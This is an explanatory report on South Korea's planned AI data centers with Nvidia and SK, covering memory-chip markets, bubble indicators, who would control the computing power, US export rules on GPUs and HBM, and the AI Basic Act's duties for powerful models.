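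SK hynix's shares fell after it reported a record second-quarter profit, then recovered part of the loss. Revenue was 0.8% below expectations, and investors worried about oversupply and higher capital spending. DRAM revenue missed forecasts by 6.8%, though the company's early agreements had kept some of its prices below market levels.

SK hynix's shares closed 10.9% higher after its third-quarter results on 28 October. Samsung's rose about 9% the same day, and much of the gain therefore reflected optimism about memory in general. SK hynix's shares had lost about 40% between late September and the Friday before the results, according to 金融界. An 11% gain from that Friday's level would still leave them about a third below their September level.

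Share prices swung even more in November. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on the 20th, when Reuters reported on the SEC's accounting inquiry. They rose 31% on the 23rd because Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive, eleven days after he resigned. SK hynix's US-traded shares gained 20% that day, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's US-traded shares surge 20% after Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Huang's return did not increase demand for memory by 20%, but it may have made the SK partnership more likely to go ahead. Broad market relief also contributed to the gain, since the Nasdaq index rose 6.5%.

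Share prices respond to surprises, so they can fall after a record profit if investors expected a bigger one. They are also a poor test for a bubble, because both lasting demand and a growing bubble would tend to raise them.

### What would separate the two views

Better evidence will come from prices, orders and the use of GPUs over the next two years.

| Indicator | Would support lasting demand | Would support a bubble |
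|---|---|---|
| HBM contract prices for 2028 | Prices hold up while shipments grow | Prices and shipments fall together |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | New commitments for 2029 and later | Cancellations, delays and write-downs |
| Buyers' funding | Customers pay for more of their GPUs from revenue | Customers need more debt and more guarantees from Nvidia |
| Installed GPUs | Paying users keep them busy | GPUs stand idle or rental prices collapse |

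If SK hynix negotiates on the same schedule as in 2026, its main HBM terms for 2028 should be known by late 2027. A lower price could reflect Samsung's growing output rather than weaker demand. If customers buy much more HBM at a somewhat lower price, demand is healthy and supply has caught up.

The $500 billion would be more credible if Nvidia greatly increased its commitments for the years after January 2029, for which it had committed little in July. Cancellations may be harder to see, because a memory maker might quietly let an important customer postpone its orders. Warning signs would include rising stocks of unsold memory and charges in Nvidia's accounts for supplies it no longer needs.

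High GPU use can also be misleading, because a developer can keep its GPUs busy by training models with investors' money or offering a free service. Rental prices are harder to dismiss, because someone has to pay them. SK Telecom, for example, would need to charge an estimated $2.50 to $3.60 per GPU per hour before accounting for interest, staff and profit. New AI factories can pay for themselves if the market price for Vera Rubin stays well above that range, but even a full data center would lose money if the price falls below $2.50 soon after it opens.

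## What does South Korea gain, and who controls the computing power?

South Korea would earn a great deal of export income from supplying memory. The data center would put a large amount of computing power in the country, but several parties would share control of it. Korean authorities would have jurisdiction over the site, Nvidia would supply the chips and much of the software, and the US government could restrict who uses them. Foreign customers may rent much of the capacity.

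### The president's summit

President Lee Jae Myung hosted the San Francisco summit at which Nvidia and SK announced their plans. About 150 executives, investors, researchers and startup founders attended, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026). Lee's speech, the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026), sets out aims but does not commit any company to anything. Lee promised that South Korea would reliably supply AI chips and build "a world-class AI hub" linking data centers with robots and other machines. Lee also wants the country to adopt AI faster than any other, and plans to start an "AI for All" program for its 50 million citizens around the end of 2026.

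The Korea Times reported that Korean and foreign companies agreed at the summit to pursue joint investment in 5 gigawatts of data centers. That capacity matches the first phase of SK Telecom's own program of 5 July, so it may be largely the same plan with foreign partners added.

It is unclear how much the state itself will spend. Lee put June's megaprojects at about 4,700 trillion won ($3.2 trillion), while AsiaOne reported more than $576 billion. The totals presumably cover different periods and projects, and most of the money would come from companies. The government has also pledged to triple AI spending this year, according to Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips*.

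Some critics accused the government of taking credit for deals that companies had made on their own. Ha Joon-kyung, Lee's senior secretary for economic growth, replied that companies led the projects but that the projects were too large for any of them to carry out alone, Electronic Times reported. His argument is more convincing for the data centers, which need permits and grid connections, than for the memory. Nvidia needed the memory anyway and had agreed on a technology partnership with SK hynix in June.

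### From selling memory to hosting computers

Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, had set out the economic reasoning in June under the name "Project Trinity", according to Seoul Shinmun's *김용범 “데이터센터, 비수도권이 유리… 지역에 첨단산업 기반 심는 효과* (2026). Korean memory would go into Korean data centers, which would run AI for Korean factories and robots, and these would need more chips. Kim wanted the data centers in areas outside the Seoul region that have spare electricity. They would need fewer new power lines there and could attract construction, maintenance and equipment companies to areas with little high-tech industry.

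However, most of the initial spending would leave the country, because Nvidia's systems would make up almost three-quarters of the estimated cost. Korean companies could compete for much of the rest, and SK hynix would earn some of Nvidia's share by supplying the memory. Data centers also employ few people once they are running. The lasting benefit to the country therefore depends on how much Korean companies and researchers use the computers.

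Korean users could benefit even if foreign customers took most of the space. In March 2026, the government began distributing GPUs from a national pool of 10,000, according to *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* (ChangHee Kim, 2026). A tenth of SK Telecom's planned 800,000 GPUs would be 80,000, eight times the size of that pool. Renting them would cost about $1.8 billion a year at the break-even price estimated earlier, before interest, staff and profit. SK and the government do not appear to have reserved any share for Korean users, who would therefore have to outbid foreign technology companies or rely on subsidies.

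South Korea would also gain expertise. Nvidia is setting up a joint laboratory with KAIST, a leading Korean science university, and has committed to fund and train researchers there for several years, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*. The laboratory will use Nvidia's Nemotron models and computing services from Nvidia's partners. Researchers trained there will be valuable to Korean companies, but they will be most familiar with Nvidia's products.

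### Growing reliance on one industry

South Korea exported $173.4 billion of semiconductors in 2025, up 22% from the year before and 24% of its total exports, according to *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Chips' share of exports has almost certainly risen since. SK hynix alone had revenue of more than $70 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over 40% of the country's chip exports for all of 2025.

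CSIS found that Chinese companies had displaced Korean exports in other industries, such as electronics, electric vehicles, batteries and petrochemicals. South Korea's trade surplus with China and Hong Kong fell from $99.7 billion in 2018 to $19.6 billion in 2025. If chip exports dropped by a third from their 2025 level and nothing else changed, the country would lose $58 billion, about three-quarters of that year's overall trade surplus. Memory prices have fallen by more than a third in past downturns.

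Hosting data centers would do little to spread this risk. If AI spending fell, SK hynix would sell less memory just as SK Telecom struggled to find tenants. Using AI in shipyards and car factories would help more, because it could raise productivity even if memory prices collapsed.

The Korea Times editorial *Korea's ambitious AI vision* (2026) welcomed the summit but asked for a detailed blueprint and noted calls for specific figures behind the memorandums. It also warned about CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that had just raised money on the stock market, and urged the government to speed up work on electricity and water supplies. CSIS worries that South Korea could remain an excellent supplier within systems that other countries design. It still recommends closer integration with American AI infrastructure, which it expects to give Korean manufacturers steadier demand.

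### How sovereign would the data center be?

Sovereign AI means a country's ability to build and run AI on systems it controls. Control over SK Telecom's planned data center would be divided as follows:

| Part | Who would control it |
|---|---|
| Land, permits and electricity | Korean authorities and SK companies |
| Memory | SK hynix makes it, but Nvidia buys it and decides which systems receive it |
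| GPUs | Nvidia designs them and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan |
| Software | Largely Nvidia |
| Permission to export the GPUs | The US government |
| AI models and daily use | The tenants, many of them probably foreign |

South Korea would still benefit from having the data center on its soil. Korean courts and regulators could inspect it and enforce Korean privacy law, and hospitals or government agencies could use AI without sending data abroad. Factories and robots that need fast responses would have less delay because the servers are nearby. But South Korea might not have exclusive control over the data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a cloud company subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Ulsan.

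ChangHee Kim, a trade compliance specialist, argues that who can use the computers, and for how long, matters more than where they are. Kim compares two organizations with the same 100 GPUs. One runs them for two days as a test, while the other trains large models on them almost every day for six months and ends up with far greater capabilities. By this standard, a foreign developer that rented most of SK Telecom's data center for years would gain more AI capability from it than South Korea would.

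Access to models is a separate problem. CSIS pointed to a temporary suspension of US allies' and partners' access to the most capable models from the AI company Anthropic. Owning a data center would not have restored that access, but it would let Korean developers train and run their own models. SK Telecom is one such developer. In 2025 the government chose it as one of five teams to develop a domestic foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.

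The government is trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia through its July memorandum with AMD. The Korean chips it will combine with AMD's are neural processing units (NPUs), made specifically for AI calculations, according to TrendForce. AMD could give Korean buyers a second source of GPUs and a stronger position in price talks with Nvidia. But AMD is also American, so its chips come under the same US export rules as Nvidia's.

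Domestic NPUs could make South Korea more independent. Rebellions, one of their main developers, merged in 2024 with a chip company that SK Telecom had founded. But Korean designers still rely on American design software and often on foreign manufacturing, and customers would have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's GPUs. Neither Nvidia nor SK has mentioned Korean NPUs as part of the 2-gigawatt plan. If SK Telecom reserved even 5% of the capacity for them, Korean chip companies would have 100 megawatts to show that their chips work at scale.

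In February, CSIS doubted that any country could achieve full AI sovereignty on its own, because AI depends on many layers of technology from different countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *CSIS on South Korea's AI Strategy*. A more realistic aim for South Korea is to keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdraws. That requires some computing capacity that Korean organizations control, models they can run themselves, and engineers who can maintain both.

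### What US export rules allow

The US government has changed its policy on AI chip exports several times since January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued that month, would have set up a worldwide licensing system, with South Korea among the most trusted countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026, according to ChangHee Kim, the US Commerce Department drafted a replacement that would have required licenses for nearly all AI chip exports. For more than 200,000 chips, a quarter of the number in SK Telecom's plan, the buyer's country would also have had to agree to build data centers in the United States.

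The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is narrower. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally withdraws most of the Diffusion Rule and does not add South Korea to the countries that need licenses for advanced AI chips. But it applies to data centers anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

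The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" for all such customers together. A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. A Rubin GPU performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so it counts for 140,000 units, and about 86 of them reach the limit. Without a license, SK Telecom could therefore rent Chinese companies only one 72-GPU rack of the roughly 11,000 that would fill its 2 gigawatts. It could not avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites, because the rule counts them together.

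The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). SK Telecom has not announced plans to serve Chinese customers, and its known potential tenants are American, so it may lose little business under the rule. SK Telecom would still have to find out who ultimately owns its customers.

The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese companies after its GPUs have arrived. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat is effective because data centers regularly need new chips. If the United States stopped exports to South Korea, the installed GPUs would keep working, but SK Telecom could not replace them when they failed or became outdated.

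South Korea has tried to secure its position through closer ties with Washington. In December 2025, it joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on trusted supply chains for AI and critical minerals, as The Korea Times (2025) reported. Membership does not guarantee exemption from license requirements. Singapore also signed, but the November rule extended those requirements to Singapore and four other countries because of the risk that chips could be diverted to China.

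In those five countries, the rule exempts qualifying buyers with American parent companies. If Washington ever treated South Korea the same way, an American tenant could still bring in its own GPUs while SK Telecom would need a license. In May, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, instead urged the US government to speed up export licensing for priority projects with South Korea (CNAS, 2026).

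### Why HBM matters for controlling AI

Governments can influence who builds powerful AI by controlling the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips need and few companies can make. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all advanced HBM. China can design AI processors and manufacture some of them, but has struggled to produce advanced HBM.

Estimates of South Korea's share range from 80% in a Korea Times editorial to roughly 90% in an Asia Society brief by Chanlett-Avery and Lee. Counterpoint's second-quarter revenue figures fall within this range.

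The United States sets the main restriction on selling HBM to China. BIS introduced it in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI. They cover HBM made in Korea because US law claims authority over certain products that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. SK hynix therefore needs a US license to ship HBM from Korea to China.

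HBM that is already part of a GPU is instead subject to the restrictions on that GPU. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased these restrictions for older chips in January 2026. The United States now reviews exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which contains HBM3E, case by case rather than presuming that it will refuse them. A Chinese company could therefore legally receive HBM inside an approved H200 while the United States blocked it from buying the same memory separately for a Chinese processor. The November rule on remote access covers GPUs that contain HBM but not separate HBM.

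The HBM control costs Korean makers little now because they can sell their entire output elsewhere. It would cost them more in a downturn, when they would need more customers. The control could also become less effective if CXMT learned to make advanced HBM in volume, and the lack of Korean supplies gives Chinese companies a strong reason to help CXMT do so.

CSIS argues that HBM gives South Korea leverage because Nvidia designs its processors around it. Nvidia can switch some orders between SK hynix and Samsung, but both are South Korean, and Micron is too small to replace them. Seoul would find this leverage hard to use, because withholding HBM would hurt the country's most important export industry and invite US retaliation. Asking for assured access to GPUs in return for assured supplies of memory would be more practical. The partnership between Nvidia and SK covers both, but the companies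 have not said whether one supply is conditional on the other.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which combined about 20 bills according to CSIS, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to the most powerful models. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations during training, along with other criteria. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they comply. ChangHee Kim writes that enforcement will begin in phases from 2027, the year SK Telecom plans to open its first AI factory with Nvidia.

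A tenant using 100,000 Rubin GPUs, an eighth of those planned for the 2 gigawatts, could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in about 26 hours. This assumes the GPUs run at 30% of their rated 4-bit speed.

These duties would generally fall on the tenant that develops the model. The Act regulates companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so it doesn't cover a landlord that provides only space and power. It probably doesn't cover a company that rents out GPUs without any models either. If SK Telecom offered customers an AI model as well as computing power, the Act's transparency rules could apply, including the duty to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI. SK Telecom would also have the safety duties for any model of its own above the threshold.

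The Act's data center provisions mainly encourage construction. They do not require owners to track how much computing power each customer uses, so the US export rule may require SK Telecom to check its customers more closely than the Korean AI law does. ChangHee Kim proposes that the two governments jointly monitor computing use and set limits on it, with higher limits for allies. SK Telecom would then have to record which customers used its GPUs and for how long.
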